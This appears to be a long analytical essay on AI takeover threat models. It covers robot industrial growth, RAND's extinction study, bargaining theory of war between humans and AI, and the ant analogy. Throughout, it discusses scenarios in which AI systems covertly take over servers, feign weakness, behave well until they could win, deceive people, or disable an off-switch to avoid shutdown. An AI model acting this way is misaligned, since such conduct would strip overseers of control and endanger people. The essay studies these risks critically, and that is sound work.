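These copies could earn money as programmers, scientists and traders, then rent more computers to run more copies. Since people could switch off the servers, the copies would also need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place to safely run servers and factories. They might get one through human allies or by secretly taking over a company's servers, as in Shulman's scenarios. From there they could develop biological weapons, build military robots or break into other people's equipment. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the internet.

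The journalist Timothy B. Lee replied in 2023 that the hard part is turning money into an army. Even an AI with a trillion dollars and the brainpower of a million workers would need a permit to build a large factory in most rich countries, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and find out what the factory was for. The workers would realise that they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. Building on a deserted island would avoid the need for a permit, but the island would have no port or airport, and building them could take years. Small secret workshops could produce rifles, but Lee thinks a global war would also require heavy equipment that only larger plants can make.

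The objection is stronger when it includes everything a factory depends on. Robots need motors, batteries and chips, which come from other factories that need machine tools, steel and electricity, and all of these need repairs. To operate without people, an AI would have to replace the whole chain, because one missing part can stop the rest. Several hundred million extra minds would help with design and planning, but they would not make concrete set faster or move heavy equipment such as transformers. The mines, power lines and chip plants would also be in plain view, and an air force could bomb them.

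However, much of Lee's case depends on the AI having to hide. A government that wanted a robot factory would issue the permit itself. Lee accepts that humans would be in trouble if they had already put AI in charge of weapons and vital infrastructure, and he wants to keep AI out of both.

### Dexterity and repair

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is among the best-known sceptics about humanoid robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that investors could spend billions of dollars on training today's humanoids without making them good with their hands. He also thinks engineers have problems to solve before people can safely stand near a walking two-legged robot. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks expects plenty of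 humanoids in about 15 years, but thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people.

Much repair work depends on dexterity. A technician who replaces a cable behind a rack of servers often can't see the socket, so she finds it by touch and feels the plug click into place. Splicing optical fibre and mending an overhead power line are harder still. An AI that could not do such jobs would depend on people to do them.

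In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thinks poor control has limited robots more than poor hardware has. He points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. People can do skilled work with fairly simple machines. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, surgeons now operate through robots, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. An AI that could do any job a person can do from a computer could presumably control such machines too. Robots already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

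The split hook is good evidence that a worker does not need a humanlike hand, but weaker evidence that a worker can do without touch, since the wearer feels the pull of the cable through a shoulder harness. Brooks and Binder are also answering different questions. Brooks writes about today's robots and how companies train them, while Binder asks what a future AI could do with similar machinery. In August 2026, he did not think AI was close to that level.

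They disagree less about price. Chips became cheap because engineers kept shrinking them, but a robot that lifts heavy loads cannot shrink in the same way. Brooks guesses that today's robots might be four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall to a quarter of its current level, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Binder's argument does not require prices to fall that far. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly wants to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it worked day and night. If it worked at a third of a person's speed and was broken half the time, it would pay for itself in about eight months, and many companies would still buy it.

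An AI that had broken with humans would still need them to maintain its robots unless robots could do the repairs. Suppose the AI has 10,000 robots working around the clock, and each needs a four-hour repair after every 500 hours of work. They would need 480 repairs a day, which take 1,920 hours of labour. If robots can do the repairs as quickly as people, 80 of them can keep the rest running. If robots cannot do the repairs at all, the AI needs 240 human mechanics on eight-hour shifts, and if those mechanics leave, every robot stops within three weeks.

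Some equipment would last longer. If 1 per cent of an AI's servers failed each week and it could not replace any, half would still be running after 69 weeks. Stocks of spare parts would keep more of them running for longer. An AI without human help might therefore have a year or two to finish building an industry that could maintain itself, and most of that industry would need to exist already.

Weapons are easier to mass-produce than robots that can do a mechanic's work. An attack drone has to fly once, for less than an hour, while a robot that maintains a power station has to handle thousands of different faults over many years. An AI could probably win battles long before it could keep the electricity supply running without people.

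### Robots that build robots

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, governments ask for the robot factories, whereas Karnofsky's critics tend to picture an AI building an army against everyone's wishes. The United States and China each fear falling behind, so they set up special economic zones where AI can build without the usual bureaucracy. Robots then construct factories that make more robots. In the darker of the two endings, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, once its robot economy can run without people. The scenario offers no evidence that governments would set up such zones, but it shows how the rivalry in the argument's second premise could remove most of Lee's obstacles.

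Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examine industrial growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill divide this growth into three phases in *When will AI transform the physical world?* In the first, AI directs human workers, so it needs no robots. Someone with little training could build complicated machinery if an AI told them which part to fit next. In the second, autonomous factories can make copies of themselves. In the third, manufacturing places individual atoms. This last phase is the most speculative, and the argument about military power does not depend on it.

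Binder estimates the speed of the middle phase from government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a tonne of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder takes the 2017 tables for 402 American industries and replaces the human workers with robots and chips. He then uses a method of John von Neumann's to calculate how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output.

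He finds that output could double about once a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because a new factory is useless without workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Once factories could also make robot workers, reinvesting far more would be profitable. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not.

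Binder also considers running factories at full capacity, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and reviving older production methods that needed more labour but less machinery. With these changes, the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time at four to eight months.

These estimates are maximums because the calculation assumes that AI can do every job in the industrial chain and that output goes where it adds most to growth. Real building booms waste a good deal through bad planning, strikes and land disputes. The estimate is also not fully independent of Karnofsky, because Binder's series grew out of a project that Karnofsky started. But the 2017 tables are public, so critics can check the result or change the assumptions.

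### Ten doublings

A small robot force can become large after relatively few doublings. Ten doublings multiply the starting number by 1,024, so 10,000 robots become about 10.2 million. The total time depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Assumption | One doubling | From 10,000 to 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's basic estimate, without fossil fuels | 18 to 24 months | 15 to 20 years |
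| Binder's basic estimate, with half of output reinvested | 20 months | 17 years |
| Binder's basic estimate | 1 year | 10 years |
| Binder's estimate with faster methods | 4 to 8 months | 3.3 to 6.7 years |
| One doubling a quarter | 3 months | 2.5 years |

Growth in the number of robots might speed up. Davidson and Hadshar think the number will probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the rate doubles after every three doublings, ten doublings take about five years and four months, compared with ten years at a constant rate. If the rate doubles after every doubling, they take about two years.

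At first, robots could also multiply faster than the economy around them, because their makers could take over existing factories. Binder notes that a humanoid uses mostly the same kinds of parts as a car, and in his model the number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. This fast start requires the car factories' owners to cooperate, so an AI that had to begin with its own 10,000 robots in a hidden valley would not have this advantage.

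Ten million robots would still be only about one for every 500 people of working age. Matching the human workforce would take nine more doublings, or nine years at one doubling a year. But a state or an AI could gain a military advantage much sooner. If two rivals' economies both double every year and one started two years earlier, that one produces four times as much and can use the extra output to make drones and artillery shells.

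### What would run short first

Raw materials would probably not prevent the first ten doublings. If a humanoid weighs 60 kilograms, ten million weigh about as much as 400,000 cars, and the world makes tens of millions of cars a year. The robots themselves would not use much electricity either. At an average of 500 watts each, they would need 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Early shortages would more likely be in precision parts and the machine tools that make them, which Binder says are already scarce.

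Electricity limits growth once robots start building an economy of their own. Power stations are expensive and so many already exist that doubling the total is slow. In Binder's model, the first doubling of electricity generation takes about four years and the second takes another two. The number of robots could double every quarter for a while, but steelworks and aluminium smelters could not keep up without more power.

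In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder derives a limit on economic growth from energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 units of energy to make and produces ten a day has a payback time of ten days. If an economy runs only on such panels and everything else is free, its growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time. The shortest possible doubling time is therefore about 0.69 times the payback time.

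Binder calculates a similar payback time for every industry, including all the inputs it uses indirectly. With today's mix of fuels, the payback time is about 41 days for oil and gas extraction, 30 for electricity, 29 for machine tools and 18 for steel. If the economy switches to solar power, electricity's payback time rises to 1.6 years, while the times for machine tools and steel hardly change. In that case, output cannot double in less than about 13 months, however many robots there are. Doubling every quarter would require a payback time of little more than four months.

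Burning coal and gas would allow faster growth but do terrible damage to the climate. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold, though a commenter on the first part of the series points out that companies can make liquid fuel from gas or coal. According to another comment, four hours of battery storage is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable, and a robot economy that needed several days' storage would have to devote much more of its industry to making batteries.

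Binder thinks solar power could grow much faster. Most of the material in today's panels protects them for decades outdoors, and would be wasted in an economy that replaced its equipment every year. He sketches a system of thin panels, cables and iron-air batteries that would last only a year. Even if it had to send power 1,000 kilometres, it would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Counting the factories that make it and the time they take to build, he estimates the system could double every 16 days. Iodine and caesium would run short after a few doublings of the world's power supply, and copper much later.

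Nobody has built this system, and it uses a kind of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make on a large scale. Binder also allows for decades of engineering advances, so the calculation is of little use for judging what an AI could do in its first years. It does show that the 13-month limit comes from today's panels and not from physics.

If energy cost nothing, Binder's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then hold growth back. He adds that robots and chips may be a tighter limit than energy because their supply chains are long. In his tables, computing has a payback time of only ten days, but that figure comes from the money value of what the industry buys and sells and does not measure how hard it would be to rebuild the industry from nothing.

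An AI whose robots traded with the rest of the world would therefore probably run short of electricity first. An AI that had turned on humans early would more likely run short of chips. It could burn coal from a captured mine, but it could no longer buy specialised chip-making machines from foreign companies. It would have to rely on the chips it already had until it could make its own.

### Whether people could stop the growth

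These shortages mostly affect how long an AI would need to build enough, and do not show that it never could. Lee's point about permits and suspicious neighbours is different because a government can stop a factory altogether by refusing a permit.

Binder doubts that all governments would refuse the robots. If one American state banned them, the factories would go to another, and if the United States banned them, China would gain a far larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed on a ban, they would have to keep every other country from importing robots and AI. He expects that "someone would say yes". Rivalry makes autonomous weapons hard to ban for the same reason, but inspectors could check a steelworks much more easily than a drone's software because a steelworks is visible by satellite.

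Binder also argues that a few jobs machines cannot do would hardly slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone displaced from other work could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is plausible economics, but it counts against an AI takeover, because the people doing the remaining task could halt the other 19. Whether humans keep any control over a robot economy may depend on whether that task is urgent, such as replacing circuit breakers, or one the machines could go without for a year.

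If an AI needs ten years to become self-sufficient, the delay also gives people ten years to catch it misbehaving. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. Like Christiano, he thinks AI systems might behave well until they could win together. Meanwhile, the robots would be making their owners rich, so shutting them down would cost more each year.

### RAND's study of human extinction

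In May 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and looked at three possible methods.

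The first was nuclear war. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. The team concluded that firing all of them would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

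Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To reduce eight billion people to 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one in two million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to that, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means.

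The last method the team considered was deliberately warming the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers called this "a true extinction threat", though they could not say what part AI would play in it. Someone would have to run chemical plants on an enormous scale and keep their purpose secret.

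The team found that an AI would need four things to succeed with any of these methods. It would have to aim at extinction, because none of the scenarios could happen by accident. It would need control of physical systems such as chemical plants or missile launchers. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep working without human maintenance, since the killing would have to continue after society collapsed.

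Self-maintenance may be the hardest of these. In the pandemic scenario, drones might spray a virus over cities, but the engineers who keep the data centres running live there. The researchers expected that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. An AI that used a plague before it had a robot economy would probably destroy itself along with most of its victims. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by having the AI wait until it has one.

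Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to cause but that the idea is not absurd. He opposes shutting down AI development, and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most dangerous gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and research on AI safety. The three methods are a sensible place to start, but studying them cannot rule out other methods. The RAND researchers also considered each method mainly by itself, although they acknowledged that an attacker might combine them, for example by using nuclear weapons on places a disease had missed.

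### Ruling people without killing them

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, argues that RAND used the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once an AI had control, the Observatory adds, it could take as long as it liked to decide whether humans should survive.

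The distinction is sound, but the ratio is a poor guide to how many deaths a takeover would require. The Dutch surrendered because a powerful army had already broken through their defences and could bomb other cities. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, or about one in 1,200, but Britain kept fighting because the sea and its air force protected it. People give up when they see no way to resist. An AI would first have to put them in that position, and whether it could would depend on how many weapons it had and how long it could supply them.

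Physical limits are a much better argument against AI causing human extinction than against AI ruling people. An AI that killed everyone would lose its mechanics, miners and power engineers, so it would immediately need robots for every essential job. An AI that ruled people could make them keep working, and would need robots only for jobs it could not trust to humans, such as guarding the servers.

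Unwilling workers can cause trouble by striking, but an AI with enough robots to run its own power stations could withstand a strike while the strikers' cities went without heat and food. The German occupiers of the Netherlands did much the same. They relied on the Dutch railways until September 1944, when about 30,000 railway workers went on strike to help the Allied advance. The Germans brought in their own railwaymen to run the trains their army needed and blocked food shipments in retaliation. The strike lasted until the liberation, and thousands of Dutch people starved that winter.

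## Why humans and AI systems might fight when both could bargain

Like the Dutch railway strike, a war between humans and an AI would hurt both sides. Even an AI with the weapons to win would lose data centres and workers, and would risk defeat. The argument's fifth premise is that AI systems would have no sufficient reason to leave humans in charge, but avoiding such a war might be one. Most conflicts end without a war, so anyone who predicts a war has to explain why the two sides would not settle.

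### What each side could get without fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two sides would fight when a bargain could leave both better off. Suppose they dispute $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

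More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, side A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides a and b. A expects p − a from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − b. Any split that gives A between p − a and p + b is better than war for both. Because war always costs something, this range exists however unequal the sides are. Fearon assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize.

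A peaceful settlement may still be very bad for humans. If humans had a 5 per cent chance of defeating an AI, and the damage the AI would suffer in a war equalled 5 per cent of what was at stake, it would rather fight than leave humans more than 10 per cent. Humans could then avoid a war and still lose control of their future by agreement. Bargaining counts against the fifth premise only if humans can harm an AI enough to demand terms that keep humans in charge.

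Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's bargaining theory of war to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026). He considers systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with people's, because the theory is not useful for a vastly stronger AI, which would lose little by fighting. Fearon argues that rational opponents fight because they have private information that they have reasons to misrepresent, because they cannot trust each other's promises, or, less plausibly, because they cannot divide what they both want. Goldstein thinks the first two problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI.

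### When both sides expect to win

In the $100 dispute, war would cost each side $20. If both sides are certain they will win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Smaller disagreements about the odds can also rule out a deal. If humans think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning and the AI thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, humans will want at least $70 and the AI at least $40, which adds up to more than $100.

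Goldstein gives several reasons why the odds would be hard to judge. A model's test scores do not translate into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI have never fought a war that either side could learn from, and some familiar weapons, such as biological ones, might not work against a machine. Researchers also have little insight into how an AI system will pursue its goals. But he accepts that the outcome might be equally hard for both sides to predict, and shared uncertainty leaves room for a deal. War becomes likely when the two sides estimate the odds differently, because a government that is sure it will win sees no reason to negotiate. He expects such disagreement partly because humans and AI may analyse the same evidence differently, and partly because many people assume that AI will never be more than a docile tool.

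Talking might not correct these mistakes. Fearon points out that each side gets better terms if it seems stronger than it is, so neither can take the other's word. A side can also weaken itself by proving its strength. An AI that had found a hidden way into a country's air defences could not prove this without helping engineers to close the gap. An AI might instead pretend to be weak so that people would leave it alone while it improved.

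Private information explains the start of a war better than its continuation. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that after a few years of civil war, the two sides usually know each other's strength and determination well, yet many such wars last much longer. Better information sometimes even makes war more likely. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Goldstein wants better tests of AI systems' military abilities and more research into how the systems work internally. These could prevent a war caused by miscalculation, but they could also convince a government that it was facing a system it could never coexist with.

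### An opponent that will be stronger next year

Two sides can agree on the odds of winning a war and still fight because one of them cannot make a believable promise. Suppose humans and an AI must divide something worth 1 this year and another 1 next year. A war this year would settle who gets both. Humans would win with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 0.2 by fighting, so fighting now is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 to the humans.

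If people wait, the AI improves and their chance of winning falls to 0.1. Next year the AI could then expect 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from a war, so it would leave people at most 0.3. Even if they kept everything this year, peace would be worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to them, so they attack now.

Both sides would prefer a deal to war. The AI expects to gain nothing from a war this year, because a one-in-ten chance of winning 2 is worth only the 0.2 it would lose by fighting. Suppose it promised people everything this year and 0.7 next year. People would get 1.7 instead of the 1.6 they expect from war, and the AI would get 0.3 instead of 0. But next year the AI could get at least 0.7 by fighting or threatening to fight. People know this in advance, so they can't rely on the promise even if the AI is sincere when it makes it. Fearon stresses that in such a case the weakening side attacks because it fears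 the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be invaded.

If humans' chance of winning falls only to 0.6, the AI would rather leave them as much as 0.8 next year than fight. Peace is then worth up to 1.8 to them, so it can hold. The dividing line is a chance of 0.4, where peace on the best possible terms is worth exactly as much as war. But humans might not get the best terms. In Fearon's own model, the rising state makes the demands. An AI in that position would offer humans only what they could expect from fighting next year, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Peace would then be worth 1.4 to them, less than war, so they would attack.

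A longer future makes the problem worse. With a third year at stake, a war now is worth 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5 to humans. If they wait and their chance of winning falls to 0.6, the best they can get is 1 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.4, so they attack even on the terms that kept the peace in the two-year case. This happens because the winner benefits every year but suffers the losses of war only once. A contest over humanity's whole future would put far more years at stake, although a war that did permanent damage would also bring greater losses.

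Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when what the rising side could secure by fighting grows, in a single step, by more than a war would destroy. In the first example, the AI's amount grows from 0 to 0.7, while a war would destroy 0.4. When humans' chance of winning falls only to 0.6, the AI's amount grows to 0.2, which is less than a war would destroy.

Goldstein expects large, fast shifts of this kind. AI improves fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, but some abilities appear suddenly, and AI that helps to improve AI could speed this up. His example of a state using force to prevent such a shift is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. He proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities. An AI might welcome a cap, because if it could prove that it would stop improving while humans still had a 0.6 chance of winning, it could expect at least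 0.2 next year instead of an attack this year.

The example probably exaggerates how ready people would be to attack. No one decides for humanity as a whole, companies earn money from more capable systems, and a government that destroyed its own AI might fall behind its rivals. Fearon also doubts that fear of a rising power alone caused the First World War. Germany's leaders were readier to risk war because they worried about Russia's growing army, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

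### Off-switches and the temptation to strike first

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, such as whether people can switch an AI off. Fearon thinks this rarely prevents a deal between states, because they can usually add money or some other concession. Powell argues that two sides could settle even an indivisible dispute by drawing lots, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize, so the real obstacle is again that neither side can trust the other to keep its promise.

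An off-switch is hard to bargain over because it changes who would win the next dispute. Goldstein says the same of an AI's right to improve itself, since even a limited right gives it some more power. States have fought over similar concessions. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. An AI that accepted an off-switch would have to trust everyone who might ever control the switch, and people who gave one up would have to trust the AI.

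The off-switch also gives an advantage to whoever acts first. Fearon compares such situations to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose humans have a 0.8 chance of winning if they strike first, the AI has a 0.7 chance if it does, and each side loses 0.2 of the value at stake by fighting. Humans then need a share of at least 0.6 to prefer peace to a surprise attack, and the AI needs at least 0.5. These shares add up to more than the whole, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that states have ever faced such an extreme case, even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking. But a working off-switch might create one, because people would win almost at once if they used it, and the AI's best hope would be to disable it beforehand.

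In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025), Wolfhart Totschnig, a philosopher at Diego Portales University in Chile, describes a similar situation, in which humanity and an AI as capable as people might each be vulnerable to the other, and this could lead to all-out war. Totschnig criticises other writers on AI risk for neglecting the possibility that an AI would deliberately try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat. He argues that their search for ways to control AI could bring about the catastrophe they want to prevent.

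Control can provoke resistance, but only if the AI is able to resist. If the off-switch is reliable and the system cannot fight back, neither side has a reason to rush into a fight. Removing the switch might let the system grow powerful enough to fight. The danger arises when the switch might fail and the AI could win a conflict, which is a reason to establish control early, before armed forces have given the system weapons.

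### An opponent that is not a state

Fearon treats each side as a single decision-maker, but AI systems have no government to bargain for them. Goldstein replies that they might form one, starting with something as small as a strike. They might also fight without one, as rebels do in a civil war. Identical copies could act together too, and Salib and Goldstein suggest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that copies with the same goals and the means to coordinate are best described as one decision-maker.

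Humans may be less unified than AI systems. As Salib and Goldstein point out, a company that shuts down a misaligned AI keeps the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate. A leader who does not suffer the consequences of a war has less reason to avoid it. Goldstein adds that politicians might blame AI for lost jobs and attack it to divert attention from problems at home.

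Copying can make a settlement more or less likely. One surprise attack is unlikely to destroy an AI that has copies in many countries, so striking first becomes less tempting. If this reduced humans' chance of winning in the example above from 0.8 to 0.6, they would need only 0.4 to keep the peace while the AI would still need 0.5, so a deal would be possible. But an AI with spare copies also loses less in a war, so it can demand more. And a government that reached an agreement with one copy would have to wonder whether the others would honour it.

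The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* (2024) argues that humans fight to survive, while AI weighs risk and reward entirely differently. But an AI indifferent to its survival would not necessarily be more warlike, since it would have no reason to resist being switched off. A more serious problem would be an AI with an all-or-nothing goal, which preferred a 10 per cent chance of controlling the whole world to certain control of 30 per cent. A lottery for control might satisfy it in theory, but no government would agree to one. By contrast, people could cheaply buy off an AI whose goal needed only a few servers.

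Differences between the two sides could also make a war harder to limit. Enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities of its own to lose. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no civilians or territory, and that its data centres may stand inside human cities. The two sides would then face a trust dilemma, like the one Katzke and Futerman see in the race to superintelligence. With the payoffs in Goldstein's illustration, restraint makes sense for a side only if it thinks its enemy is more likely than not to hold back too.

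Fearon thinks two opponents who can talk should find this kind of problem easy to solve if coordination is their only obstacle. An AI could certainly talk. Goldstein suggests that people announce in advance how they would retaliate for each kind of attack, for example by naming a particular computing cluster they would destroy for each city the AI destroyed. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed similar lists in 1955. Goldstein's threats would deter an AI only if it needed those clusters and had no copies of itself elsewhere.

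### Promises that the other side can check

An AI might make more believable promises than a state can. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI as capable as people could help countries make binding commitments, and an AI might use similar methods to bind itself. Its makers can copy it, test it in thousands of imaginary situations and examine its internal workings, none of which anyone can do to a president. But in the two-year example, humans would need proof that next year's AI would accept 0.3 when it could get 0.7 by fighting, and present methods cannot provide it. A proof about this year's system would also have to cover any successor it helped to build.

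People would find it even harder to prove their own good faith. They have no source code to show, and an election or a change of management can put someone else in charge. An AI that had made a perfectly reliable promise could still fear that people would switch it off, and might strike first for that reason.

Salib and Goldstein ask whether law could help. They start with a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or leave the other alone. Each gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. For humans, an "attack" includes switching off or retraining an AI, and software companies routinely replace old products. The threat of legal punishment would do little to deter a misaligned AI, because it already expects people to shut it down.

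One possible law would forbid people to delete AIs needlessly but still let owners make them work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, AIs that obey under this law get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. The result is peaceful but not generous, and it is fragile. If a lone attacker could get only 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to give AIs more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. And because every protection for AIs leaves people with less, AIs would have reason to doubt that the protections would last.

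Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. An AI might then supply a cancer cure in return for computing power. No contract could reliably prevent an all-out attack, since nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small deals, and the profits from future trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

As a rough estimate from their payoffs, trade would have to add more than 2,000 to each side's 3,000 before either did better by leaving a peaceful partner alone than by attacking it. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better by attacking. If trade added 2,500, each side should hold back only if it saw more than a two-in-three chance that the other would do the same. If trade added 12,000, a chance of just over one in 11 would be enough. Trade could therefore make peace much easier, but it would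 not guarantee it.

Some of these proposals would also make AI stronger. An AI with property, for example, could buy more computers. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to fight or negotiate over. This would also give an AI the secure base that Karnofsky thought it would need. Goldstein also proposes letting AIs take part in democratic government, because democracies almost never go to war with one another. But the voters in those democracies were all human, and AIs could copy themselves many times before an election. In the two-year example, the war began because the AI was growing stronger, so these concessions would be safer with a limit on its growth that people could check.

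Trade also keeps the peace only while people have something to sell that an AI cannot get more easily by force. Salib and Goldstein think people could continue to have such things to sell for longer than many expect, even after AI can do every job better than people.

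## Humans and ants, and other analogies

A common reply to the suggestion that people could keep trading with a far more capable AI is that people don't trade with ants. The comparison supports the argument's fifth premise, that AI systems would have no sufficient reason to leave humans in charge. It is older than the debate about trade, and its best-known version comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking.

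### The anthill and the dam

In 2015 a teacher of AI asked Hawking on Reddit how to answer students who thought he was warning about evil machines. Hawking replied that the real risk was competence. "You're probably not an evil ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice," he wrote, but someone building a hydroelectric plant would flood an anthill that was in the way, and "too bad for the ants". The session's archive, *Science AMA Series*, dates the questions to 27 July and Hawking's answers to 8 October, the day UPI (2015) reported the remark.

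The physicist Max Tegmark, who reprinted the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015), probably used the image of the dam and the anthill before Hawking did. It appears in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), his answer to a question that the website Edge put to scientists that year. The essay has no exact date, but in it Tegmark calls the Future of Life Institute, which began in 2014, "newly formed". Tegmark was president of the institute, which works on the risks of AI, and Hawking was on its scientific advisory board. Tegmark told the story again in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, in the October 2015 issue of Scientific American.

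People who repeat the comparison usually claim that the gap in power is vast, that the stronger party doesn't care what happens to the weaker, and that the weaker has nothing to offer. Hawking's remark covers the first two claims, but he did not discuss whether ants could be useful. In another answer, he said that self-improving machines might surpass human intelligence by more than humans surpass snails.

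Rendall and colleagues quote Hawking's ant analogy to make a modest point, that a superintelligence could harm people as a by-product of unrelated goals, for instance by using up resources they need. The analogy is enough to show that harm does not require hatred, but not that powerful beings are always indifferent to weak ones. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped work on a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because the reservoir threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Congress exempted the dam from the law a year later and the valley flooded, but biologists had already moved some of the fish to another river, where they survived. The fish were as powerless as Hawking's ants, but they survived because some people cared about them, even though they lost their original habitat because others cared more about the dam.

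### What a million ants would charge

In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) challenges the claim that the weaker party has nothing to offer. She first estimates the cost of hiring an ant colony. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. Foraging ants usually collect more than they eat, so she guesses it would take $5 to attract them.

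A colony of meat ants might take three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass, or about 70 grams a day. Grace thinks this is more than the crumbs that fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner in the United States costs around $35 an hour, so the colony would be cheaper than a cleaner who took more than nine minutes. Her figures are guesses, and most diners would not want ants on the floor, but sweeping is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage. They could also clean the inside of a pipe or carry glue to a crack in a wall, which people find much harder.

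Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell ants what to do or explain that sugar is payment, and an ant may be unable to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Both sides would gain if a colony could understand even a simple offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the kitchen. AI and humans can already talk to each other. A superintelligence might have ideas that no human could follow, but Grace points out that humans could still understand "go over there and we won't kill you".

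She concedes that humans may eventually have less to offer AI than ants have to offer humans. Ants can do many things that people cannot, whereas AI will probably be able to do everything people can at some point. But she sees no reason to expect this to happen just when AI becomes very powerful, and thinks people might keep some niche uses for a while. She adds that trading with a creature that has no skills can still be worthwhile if it agrees to get out of the way.

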